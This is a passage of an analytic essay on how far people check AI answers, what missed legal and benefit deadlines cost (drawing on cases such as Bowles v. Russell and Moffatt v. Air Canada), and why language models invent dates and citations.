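Visible sources could make people more careful, or they could make a wrong answer look well founded. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 308 US adults. Participants read responses from a fictional AI called Theta before answering yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers gave each response an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

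| What came with Theta's wrong answer | Participants who gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 82.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 76.9% |

Sources alone cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points, but most of that benefit disappeared when the answer also included an explanation. This matters because assistants usually explain their answers.

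The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, so many participants might have answered wrongly without Theta. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants accepted about half of the AI's wrong answers, but they too had only two options, so random guessing would have matched the AI half the time.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. Those who did click spent about twice as long on the question. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% when participants had sources but didn't open them. Some of this difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to click. After opening a real and generally accurate source, participants still got the question wrong 63% of the time, possibly because they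 opened the wrong one of the three or missed the relevant line.

People also did not check wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones, evidently because the wrong answers didn't make them suspicious. When Theta gave sources without an explanation, participants clicked on them for 28.2% of its correct answers and 27.9% of its wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference in checking between right and wrong answers among participants who saw no uncertainty display.

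Smaller studies also found little checking. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students still clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system, and about 12% of the time on ChatGPT. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), which compared several ways of displaying sources, participants opened the full text of a source less than once per round in every design.

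Citations may be more useful when people already know that a system makes mistakes. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two experiments with a chatbot that reported figures, such as the share of customers who completed a purchase. Citations appeared to lower participants' accuracy ratings for incorrect claims when the chatbot was sometimes wrong, and tended to raise their ratings for correct claims when it was always right.

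Participants also accepted wrong answers less often when Theta's explanation contradicted the answer (69.7%) than when it was consistent with it (83.3%). For example, one answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. An invented deadline such as "ten weeks" rarely comes with such a clue, because the rest of the answer need not contain anything that conflicts with it.

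In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how the wording of an AI's answers affects people in a pre-registered experiment with 404 participants. When the AI expressed doubt, especially in the first person, participants were less likely to rely on its wrong answers to medical questions, and their own answers were more accurate.

Showing people more detail about an AI's uncertainty can make them check its answers less. Villavicencio and colleagues showed one group a diagram of the AI's reasoning with an uncertainty score for each step. This group ran fewer searches and opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no scores. Some participants seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. Another group saw the uncertain words highlighted and agreed with the AI slightly more often (73% versus 67%). Neither display significantly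 changed the share of questions people got right.

### Legal advice from an AI and from a lawyer

None of those experiments used official procedures. The closest evidence is from *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), which showed people in the UK 18 legal problems about traffic, planning and property. ChatGPT had written half of the advice each participant saw, and lawyers had written the rest. Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

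In the first experiment, with 100 people, those who did not know who had written the advice gave the AI's advice an average score of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment with 78 people found a smaller gap in the same direction (7.08 versus 6.82). When participants knew the source, the scores did not differ significantly (7.42 for the AI and 7.30 for the lawyers), so labelling advice as AI-written did not make people noticeably more cautious than they were with a lawyer's. In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the two kinds of advice apart at a rate better than chance.

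In one example, a council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence, and the AI recommended complying to avoid possible fines. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A reader who saw only the AI's answer could have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

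The ratings measure what people say they would do with someone else's problem. Participants could not look anything up and had nothing to lose, so the experiments show that AI legal advice is believable, but not that people act on it without checking it.

### Why an exact date is convincing

An exact deadline such as "by 14 March" may also sound better founded than a vague one such as "in the spring". The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to have grounds for what they say. If a friend says the post office shuts at 5.45, a listener assumes the friend has seen the opening hours, whereas "around six" sounds more like a guess.

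In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (2012), Zhang and Schwarz found that people treated an estimate in fine units, such as days, as more accurate than an equivalent estimate in coarse ones, such as years. The effect disappeared when participants had reason to doubt that the speaker was following the normal rules of conversation.

The listener's assumption fails with a language model, because an exact date can be a guess. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. Readers who think of the assistant as a knowledgeable speaker would be misled, but those who think of it as a text predictor might not be. The experiments on AI answers described above do not show which reaction is more common, because they varied sources, explanations and expressions of doubt but not the precision of a date or figure.

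Precision also affects whether a reader needs to look further. A reader told that a deadline is "in the spring" still needs to find the date to plan around it. An exact answer removes that reason to check, even if the reader finds it no more believable. Researchers could separate the effect on belief from the effect on checking by giving people the same wrong deadline in an exact or a vague form, asking how sure they are of it, and recording whether they open the official page.

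### Checkable and checked

There are good reasons to doubt premise 2. People can check a procedural fact against an official source in a few minutes, for free, but they have no such way to check whether the carer has "a strong case". People may also take more care when they have more to lose. Some participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study wrote that they were wary of using AI for medical research, and the participants as a group opened links far more often than the people in Pew's browsing data.

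However, that comparison is weak evidence about stakes. The participants had the links and a search panel, they were taking part in a study, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. An experiment to test whether stakes matter would have to vary what people could lose while keeping the task the same.

The objection also treats two properties as one. A statement is checkable if a source exists that would settle it, and checked if the reader has actually consulted that source. Being checkable lowers *b* only for readers who check. Whether checking is worth the trouble depends on four things, and on a simple account a reader should check when

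*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from acting on it and *c* is the cost of checking in time and effort. Suppose the carer would lose £1,000 by missing the deadline, the answer has a 2% chance of being wrong and a check would catch nine errors in ten. Checking is then worth £18 to the carer, which is probably more than ten minutes' effort. For the opening hours of a shop, the same sum might come to a few pence.

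Low click rates therefore do not prove that people check too little. If most answers are right and most questions trivial, people can sensibly skip most checks. But readers don't know *p* and have to estimate it from how the answer looks, and a fluent explanation can make *p* seem smaller without changing it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale.

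The other difficulty is that *d* and *c* depend on how much the reader already knows. To check the deadline, the carer has to know that the benefit is Carer's Allowance, that the rules differ between England and Scotland, and that a reconsideration comes before an appeal. An adviser who knows all this can confirm it in seconds. Someone who doesn't may type the assistant's words into a search engine and find a page that seems to agree.

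A check could miss the error in each of the faulty answers from the first section, for a different reason. A search for "42 days" leads to a Scottish government page, which would appear to confirm the misapplied deadline. An old leaflet could appear to confirm the outdated route. The incomplete answer would pass, because the one-month limit for the tribunal is real. No page would show that the certificate of dispute is invented, so the carer would have to read the whole guide, notice that it never mentions a certificate and be confident that no other page does.

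Assistants do not always make the official source easy to find. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its answers to voters' questions. Checking with a second assistant is not safe either, particularly if the question already contains the error. Laughlin describes a test in which Which? asked six AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the wrong figure and gave advice on investing all £25,000.

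This evidence makes Premise 2 plausible but does not prove it for the decisions that matter most. People open few sources, and do not reliably open them when the answer is wrong. But the evidence does not show that they check deadlines less than opinions, since they readily accept AI opinions too. The argument does not depend on that difference, because the other three quantities in the formula can still make a false deadline more harmful.

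### People and situations the studies leave out

Villavicencio and colleagues required participants to have a degree and experience with language models. Schneiders and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers aged 18 to 60, which excludes most people dealing with a state pension. The browsing study by Shi and colleagues and the experiment by Agarwal and Sen covered only desktop computers, although phones have less room for sources and make comparing two pages more awkward.

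Older people may need separate study. They are less likely to say they read AI summaries, but Agarwal and Sen found some evidence that the summaries reduced clicks more among older users. An average for the age group could hide a smaller group who rely heavily on the summaries.

These studies also provide little evidence about people who read official pages in a second language, people who have trouble reading, or relatives who ask on someone else's behalf. Checking is probably harder for these people, and that difficulty also makes an assistant that answers in plain words or in their own language more attractive.

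The experiments also did not follow anyone who had a real letter from an authority and a deadline for answering it. Such people might check more because they have more to lose, or less because they are short of time and relieved to have an answer. Researchers would need to ask them about phone calls and visits as well as record their browsing, because a carer who reads an AI answer and then rings Citizens Advice leaves the same browsing log as one who reads it and waits until 10 May.

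## What a missed deadline costs and who bears the loss

A carer who trusts the invented ten-week limit and writes to the DWP on 10 May is 39 days late. The carer could lose just as much by being one day late, because under many deadlines people keep the full right until the last day and then lose it entirely. By contrast, interest on an unpaid bill grows daily, so a small mistake about the date costs little.

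Suppose a right is worth *V*, the last day to use it is *D*, and an official or court accepts a late request with probability *r*. Someone who acts on day *t* can then expect to lose

0 if *t* ≤ *D*, or (1 − *r*) × *V* if *t* > *D*

The formula does not include how many days late the person is, although a long delay often makes *r* smaller. Premise 3, that the loss from acting on a false procedural fact is often large and final, depends on how often *V* is large and *r* is small. The best evidence comes from mistakes by judges, officials and lawyers, because courts had to establish what they told people.

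### A judge's three extra days

Keith Bowles was serving 15 years to life for murder in Ohio when he asked a federal court to review his conviction. The court refused, and he missed the 30-day limit for an appeal. He then asked for more time. The law let the judge reopen the period for 14 days, but the judge's order of 10 February 2004 gave him 17, until 27 February. Bowles filed on 26 February, a day before the date in the order and two days after the real deadline.

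The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Bowles was too late. The majority opinion in *Bowles v. Russell* (Thomas, 2007) held that Congress had set the limit by statute and that courts had no power to make exceptions out of fairness. *The Supreme Court's Most Kafkaesque Decision* (Dorf, 2007) points out that Bowles lost his one chance to have a federal appeals court review the case. He might have lost the appeal anyway, so *V* here is the value of a chance to win it.

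Justice David Souter's dissent in the same case explains that the mistake went unnoticed because three days were too few to alarm either side's lawyers. They could not have reliably checked the deadline by counting from the date the judge signed the order, because the 14 days ran from the day the clerk entered it, which could be later. An earlier judgment in the case was dated 10 July, but the clerk did not enter it until 28 July. To be sure of the deadline, Bowles's lawyer would have had to ring or visit the courthouse. Souter thought it reasonable to rely on "a facially plausible date" from a federal judge. A date from an AI assistant can be just as plausible, but it has none of a judge's authority, so the person who trusted it would have a weaker excuse.

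Thomas gave an even harsher example of a strict limit. The Supreme Court's clerk had refused a petition from Ryan Heath Dickson, a prisoner facing execution, because it arrived one day late. The authorities executed him in April 2007, and no justice had seen his petition.

State courts have reached similar results. In *Nguyen v. Young*, a California trial judge put a garbled provision into the judgment that seemed meant to give the losing side more time. The appeal came more than two months late, and the Court of Appeal dismissed it. In *Lucien Choiniere v. Mr. Andrew Sheldon et al*, a 2025 Vermont case, a judge found that a small claims court had no power to grant the extra time it had given for an appeal.

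Some deadlines are less strict than this. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamer v. Neighborhood Housing Services of Chicago* (2017), a late appeal in federal court must fail if a statute sets the deadline, but a deadline set only by a court's own rules is not absolute in the same way. A person who gets only a date from an assistant cannot tell which kind of deadline it is.

### Outdated advice on an earnings limit

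Crossing a threshold by a small amount can also cause a large loss. Charles Richmond, a welder for the US Navy in San Diego, retired in 1981 because of poor eyesight and received a disability pension. He also drove a school bus part-time. At the time, he would lose the pension only if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay in two consecutive years. In 1982 Congress changed this to any single year.

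Four years later Richmond had the chance to work overtime and asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him about the two-year rule and gave him an official form that confirmed it. The form had been correct when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran the pension scheme, wrote it in 1981. Richmond took the overtime, earned $19,936 that year and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

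Richmond lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). The Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only where a statute authorises them, and the statute denied him the money he claimed. The Court also feared that making the government pay for wrong advice would bring endless lawsuits and lead agencies to cut back the free information they give the public.

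Richmond earned about $7,400 more in 1986 than his average for the previous four years, so he probably came out ahead in cash. But he had worked the extra hours expecting to keep the pension as well. In an older case that the justices followed, a federal agent had told a farmer that his entire wheat crop qualified for government insurance. The farmer lost the crop before he learned that part of it did not qualify, and by then it was too late to insure it elsewhere.

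The ruling does not excuse every official mistake. The Federal Circuit (2005), an appeals court that hears federal pension disputes, criticised a review board for relying on Richmond's case while ignoring OPM's duty to show that it had given someone notice. The court explained that wrong advice does not oblige an agency to reach the wrong result, but that the agency can still face other consequences for its errors.

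### Free advice and professional advice

British employment tribunals have more freedom to forgive a late claim. In the cases that follow, an employee had three months from losing the job to claim unfair dismissal, plus extra time for conciliation through ACAS, a public body that also gives free advice on workplace disputes. A tribunal could accept a later claim only if claiming in time had not been "reasonably practicable" and the employee had then acted reasonably quickly. Not knowing the deadline could be enough if the ignorance was reasonable.

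Wrong or incomplete official advice can make it reasonable to miss a deadline. In *DHL Supply Chain v Fazackerley* (2018), ACAS had advised a dismissed worker to finish his employer's internal appeal before considering a tribunal claim, and the deadline passed while he did so. The appeal tribunal upheld the decision to accept his claim, as Youngs (2026) explains in *Mr V D Udila v Bylor Services Limited*.

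Udila, the claimant in Youngs's own case, was less fortunate. An ACAS officer had asked him by email whether he was going ahead, adding "2years for a hearing". Udila, whose first language is not English, took this to mean that he had two years to claim. His deadline was 21 June 2025, and he filed on 8 September. Youngs accepted that Udila had made a simple error and expressed sympathy, but dismissed the claim because ACAS had not given him incorrect information and he could have asked about the limit or searched online. Many search results pages now open with an AI summary, so the search that a tribunal expects of a claimant could produce a wrong date.

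It can be hard to tell bad advice from a misunderstanding. Jacqueline Cross, a nurse, came away from a phone call with ACAS believing that she could claim at any time after her employer had answered her grievance. Her employer answered in November 2021, seven weeks after her deadline had passed. A judge ruled that her mistake was unreasonable, although nobody had asked her exactly what ACAS had said. Crowther (2024), in *Jacqueline Cross v NHS Somerset Clinical Commissioning Group*, set that decision aside and sent the question to a different tribunal.

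People who pay for advice can be worse off in this respect. Under the Dedman principle, named after a 1973 Court of Appeal case, a claimant who has consulted a skilled adviser cannot plead reasonable ignorance of the time limit, even if the adviser got it wrong or the advice was brief and free. Ahmed Allem's solicitor filed his claim four days late. Da Costa (2026), in *Mr Ahmed Allem v Babonbo Ltd*, accepted that Allem had not known the limit and was surprised to learn he had missed it, but had to strike out the claim. Allem might be able to sue the solicitor, but he can no longer pursue the claim against his employer.

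None of these judgments settles how a tribunal should treat a wrong deadline from an AI assistant. If the assistant counted as a skilled adviser, the user would bear the loss from its mistake. Otherwise the user would have to show that trusting it was reasonable, and the employer would probably reply that the official guidance was easy to find. The question is likely to come up because, according to the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's article *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal*, people now routinely use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to draft claim forms.

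Leaving out a required document can have the same effect as missing the deadline. Eady, then president of the Employment Appeal Tribunal, considered the cases of several people who had tried to appeal within the 42-day limit but sent incomplete papers. She refused some of them an extension. An assistant that gives the right deadline but an incomplete list of documents could therefore still prevent someone from appealing.

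### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal found that a customer had relied on a chatbot's false account of a procedure and lost money. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The chatbot told Moffatt that they could travel first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow requests after travel.

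Moffatt booked flights there and back for about C$1,640, and phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the ban on later applications, so even phoning the airline did not expose the mistake. Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but did not refund the difference.

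Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. He accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, because Moffatt had looked into the reduced fare beforehand and followed the chatbot's instructions afterwards. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers found that the airline was responsible for its whole website and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

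The case proves that a customer relied on the chatbot's answer, but not that a language model invented the rule. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, and the conversation happened about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The reply could have been a scripted answer that someone wrote incorrectly or failed to update.

### A tax authority's chatbot

People misled by a government chatbot are in a weaker position than Moffatt. The chatbot in the British government's Gov.uk app, which draws its answers from more than 80,000 pages of official guidance, was 90% accurate in final testing. According to Which?, anyone who acts on a wrong answer still owes the correct tax and can be penalised for missing a deadline or paying too little.

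As a narrow exception, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, may have to stand by its own wrong advice if the taxpayer reasonably relied on it and enforcing the law would be unfair enough to amount to an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the taxpayer did and whether the taxpayer would end up worse off. Which? thinks the exception is unlikely to help users of the chatbot, because the app repeatedly shows warnings to check the official guidance and links to it.

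Air Canada's chatbot also linked to the correct page, but that did not protect the airline. The Gov.uk app differs in that it gives explicit warnings. Also, a tax authority, like OPM in Richmond's case, normally has to apply the statute, while an airline can choose to honour a mistaken offer.

A taxpayer may find it even harder to complain about an omission. When Which? asked about rental income, the chatbot gave the 5 October deadline for new landlords to register for a tax return. It did not mention the digital reporting rules that have applied since April 2026 to landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. A landlord who broke those rules could not point to any false statement in the answer.

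### Google's answer on a California appeal

When a California court refuses to send a dispute to private arbitration, the side that wanted arbitration can appeal. Shatz (2026), in *¡Ay, yai, AI! Another Horror Story*, reports that when people googled the deadline for this appeal, the AI Overview typically gave it as 20 days. Shatz, who runs a law firm's West Coast appeals practice, tried several versions of the question and got the same figure each time, with slightly different wording.

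The normal limit for filing an appeal is 60 days after someone serves notice of the court's decision or 180 days after the decision, whichever comes first. No court may extend it out of fairness or because both sides agree, as Jenkins explains in *Meinhardt v. City of Sunnyvale*. Under the state's *Rules Relating to the Supreme Court and Courts of Appeal*, a court must dismiss a late appeal.

Google's answer misapplied a real 20-day limit that covers only a small group of cases. A 2016 law called for faster appeals in disputes over alleged abuse of an elderly or dependent adult, if the court has given one side priority for an early trial. The Judicial Council of California's *Appellate Procedure*, a consultation paper, proposed that these appeals have a 20-day limit, which took effect in July 2017. The official comment in the California Rules of Court (2017) lists the limit among "very limited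 exceptions" to the normal time.

The wording of the sources may have contributed to Google's answer. The paragraph that sets the limit, in *Rule 8.712. Notice of appeal* (2017), refers to an order denying a petition to compel arbitration, without repeating that the rule covers only this special group. A guide for lawyers by Poster contrasts the 20 days with "the usual 60 days" in similar terms. Software that fetched either passage without its surrounding text could easily produce the same answer. The committee that drafted the rule considered describing the exceptions more fully in the main rule on appeals, but decided that this would make that rule longer and possibly harder to understand.

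These searches show what Google displayed, but not whether anyone relied on it and lost an appeal. If someone did, *Moffatt* would be a weak guide to whether Google had to pay, because Rivers based his decision on the airline's relationship with its own customer. Even a successful claim against Google would bring only money and would not revive the appeal.

### Too late, too early or not at all

Google's mistake would not harm someone who read it on day 5, because an appeal filed by day 20 is valid. Whether a wrong date leads people to act too late, too early or not at all often matters more than how far off it is.

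| Error | What a person who trusts it does | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| The stated date is later than the real one | Acts after the real deadline | Loses the right, unless someone accepts a late request |
| The stated date is earlier than the real one | Hurries | Keeps the right, but may send weaker papers |
| The answer wrongly implies that time has run out | Gives up | Loses a right they still had |

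When the stated date is too late, a larger error makes more people miss the real deadline, but it doesn't increase what each of them loses. The judge's three extra days could hurt Bowles only if he filed during them. If an answer invents a ten-week limit where the real one is one month, everyone who relies on it and takes more than a month files late. People often have good reasons to use all the time they have. Souter noted that Bowles's lawyer waited because filing the appeal would start the deadlines for the next stages of the case.

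A date that is too early does little harm only if people see it before it passes. If 60 people who could appeal in California each googled the limit on a different day of the 60-day period, 20 would see the AI's answer while they could still meet its 20-day limit. The other 40 would conclude that they were too late, although some would still have more than a month left. Most people considering an appeal probably search sooner than this, so the real share who wrongly conclude they are too late would be smaller, but not zero.

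A false statement that something is impossible, or no longer possible, can have lasting effects. The Supreme Court's opinion in Richmond's case describes how a US consular official told a pregnant woman that she could not return to the United States in her condition, though no law prevented her from travelling. Her son was born abroad, and in 1961 the justices rejected his claim to American citizenship. An assistant makes the same kind of error when it tells a voter that registration has closed while it is still open.

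The harm from a wrong figure also depends on whether it is too high or too low. Richmond lost part of his pension because the limit he was given was too high. If the specialist had given him a limit that was too low, he might have turned down overtime he could safely have worked, and he would have had little reason to discover the mistake.

### Why few losses come to light

Someone who wrongly believes that the deadline has passed usually files nothing, so no court or agency learns of the mistake. For this group, the chance that nobody notices in time (*u* in the formula for expected harm) is close to one.

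People who file late often gain nothing by explaining where they got the date. Under a strict rule like the one in Bowles's case, the reason for the delay makes no difference. Australia's Fair Work Commission has repeatedly held that ignorance of a legal time limit does not excuse a delay, as it noted in *Mr Branden Deysel v Electra Lift Co*. Judges in such cases therefore have little reason to ask whether the date came from a chatbot.

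Proving reliance also takes evidence and persistence. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and pursued less than C$900 for about 15 months. Someone without a screenshot may be unable to reproduce the answer. Shatz found that even identical Google searches often return different wording. Companies can also settle complaints privately. Air Canada offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon, and Anysphere refunded Cursor users after the one-device email. By contrast, fabricated case citations regularly come to light because judges and opponents can look them up.

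But some late cases that involve AI would have been late without it. HRD's *FWC slams AI-generated application after ChatGPT-drafted dismissal claim* reports that Branden Deysel used ChatGPT to draft his claim, which was 919 days late. He blamed the delay on not knowing his rights and on fear of retribution, not on a date from ChatGPT. In *Berman v. Matteucci*, an American case that the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes, a prisoner said ChatGPT had shown him a new legal argument. His time limit had expired in 2012, and the judge held that discovering a new argument did not extend it.

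People may also blame AI for their own conduct. A man in Nova Scotia blamed an AI tool for several false statements he had made to a court. The appeal judge dismissed his case in August 2026, finding that it was "not about a rogue AI tool" (Mach, 2026, *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI*).

Among these chatbot and AI cases, only *Moffatt* contains a finding that someone relied on a false procedural fact and lost money as a result. This single finding is little evidence of how often such losses happen, because the people most likely to suffer them are among the least likely to appear in a judgment, and it does not support a high estimate either.

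### Extensions and refunds

Many losses are reversible, which counts against premise 3. Lost money is the easiest to restore. A refund left Moffatt roughly where the correct answer would have, apart from the time it took, but no payment could have restored Bowles's appeal.

People can also keep some or all of their rights after missing a deadline. A care worker in Scotland filed several claims late on the same form. In *Mr O Akanni v Precious Care Services Ltd*, Robison (2026) dismissed the claims about whistleblowing, breach of contract and unpaid wages, but allowed the discrimination claims to go ahead because a more flexible test applied to them. Benefits tribunals can also accept some late appeals, which might help the carer in Leeds.

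Courts sometimes soften a deadline that looks absolute. Under a California law, a company loses its right to insist on arbitration if it pays the arbitrator more than 30 days after the due date. Advocate's *Appellate Reports* covers a 2025 case in which the state's Supreme Court interpreted the law to allow some excuses.

Asking for an exception takes time and money and causes worry. If *k* is that added loss, the expected loss after a missed deadline is closer to (1 − *r*) × *V* + *k*. Cross's employment ended in April 2021, and in January 2024 she was still waiting to learn whether a tribunal would hear her unfair dismissal claim.

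People also have to know that they are late and that they can ask for more time. *Rudometkin v. Driscoll* (Garcia, 2026), a federal appeals ruling from August 2026, concerned two people without lawyers who had missed their deadlines. David Rudometkin's notice of appeal was due within 60 days and arrived on day 69. Evangelistic Godson's was due within 30 days and arrived on day 37. The court decided to treat a late notice as a request for more time if the notice acknowledged the delay, explained it and asked for relief.

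Rudometkin's notice did all three, so the court sent his case back for a judge to consider extra time. Godson's did not, and the court dismissed his appeal, although he missed his deadline by two fewer days than Rudometkin. Someone who trusts a false deadline would probably fail the same test, because they would think they were on time and have no reason to explain why they were late.

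## Why language models invent citations, numbers and dates

The total harm from false deadlines depends partly on how often assistants produce them. Few researchers have studied deadlines alone, but several have studied birthdays and other facts that a model can only memorise. Courts and journals have also provided many invented citations to count.

### Facts without a pattern

A language model can spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from anything else it has learned about them. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast between systematic and arbitrary facts in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. Nothing about *The Shining* determines that it came out in 1977, but anyone who knows how decimals work can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754.

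Kalai and Vempala first linked arbitrary facts to a minimum rate of hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to cover questions and the answer "I don't know".

Their proof uses the model as a judge of other statements. Half of the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random errors. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model cannot tell someone's real birthday from the 364 wrong dates, it will misjudge many of these statements, and for the same reason it will produce wrong dates when it generates text. Kalai and colleagues express the link as

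err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, and it is tiny for birthdays. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which they give a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model with a large *δ* could predict its training text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

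### The singleton rate

The singleton rate is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text. Suppose the text contains ten statements of deadlines. Five give the deadline for online tax returns and three give the one for a passport refund. The other two give the closing dates for a village's allotments and for a school's uniform grant. Each of these appears only once, so the singleton rate is 2 in 10, or 20%.

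Alan Turing devised a method that uses this number to estimate how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the sample consists of things seen only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that the next item will be new. So if people asked about deadlines in the same proportions as the text mentions them, a model trained on the ten statements would have no information about roughly a fifth of later questions. If it answered those questions anyway, nearly all the dates it gave for them would be wrong.

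Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where sr is the singleton rate, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question and *N* is the number of training examples. For calendar dates *m* is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third term depends heavily on the amount of text. With a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum error rate is 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. For 10,000 examples the result is negative, so the bound gives no information.

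The bound holds only if the training text contains no errors, each fact has one correct answer and one way of writing it, and that answer is equally likely to be any of the options, whatever the answers to other questions. It applies to a model straight after pretraining, and post-training can reduce the errors. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to the rest would make none. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They argue that hallucinations persist partly because tests give no credit for abstaining, which a later section covers.

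In the simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. In some cases, they halved it by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which made the model less well calibrated.

Other researchers question how widely the bound applies. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the 2023 result gives no useful bound once the training text is large enough relative to the number of statements it leaves out. Uzunoglu and colleagues object to the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. When they trained models to propose new materials and DNA changes, training data with more one-off facts led to more correct discoveries, so some guesses about unseen facts are evidently much better than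 others.

### How well deadlines fit

Official deadlines and thresholds are arbitrary, and many are local. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) mention notes of town meetings as a likely source of facts that appear only once in the training text. The closing date for a council's hardship fund might appear only in such notes. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear often. The British deadline for online tax returns probably also appears often enough that models rarely get it wrong.

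The bound does not predict outdated deadlines, because an old deadline may have been mentioned thousands of times, in which case it is not a singleton. Models are especially prone to giving outdated annual tax thresholds, because each year's figure has only twelve months to accumulate mentions before a new one replaces it.

Deadlines also have fewer plausible answers than birthdays, because rule-makers favour periods such as 14, 28, 30, 60 and 90 days. If there were only ten options, *m* would be 9 and the second term of the bound would be 22 percentage points, enough to cancel out a singleton rate of 20%. The bound would then no longer guarantee any errors, even though a model guessing among ten equally likely options would still be wrong nine times out of ten.

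Some deadlines are more common than others, so a model can often guess correctly. Suppose three quarters of a country's benefits allow one month for a challenge. A model that always guesses "one month" for a benefit it has never seen will be right three quarters of the time. The people who get the wrong answer will have no way of knowing it was a guess, and friends who asked about other benefits may tell them the assistant is reliable.

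### Invented citations

The best evidence of invention outside the laboratory comes from citations, because a cited work either exists or does not. The most famous case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about them, the lawyers supplied apparent copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined them $5,000.

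Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions like this one. It includes cases in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A month earlier, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 confirmed or suspected British cases.

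Most of the Americans in Charlotin's database had no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 entries for people representing themselves and 587 for lawyers in October 2026. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the law firms involved had no more than 25 lawyers.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. He also thinks the total is small, all things considered.

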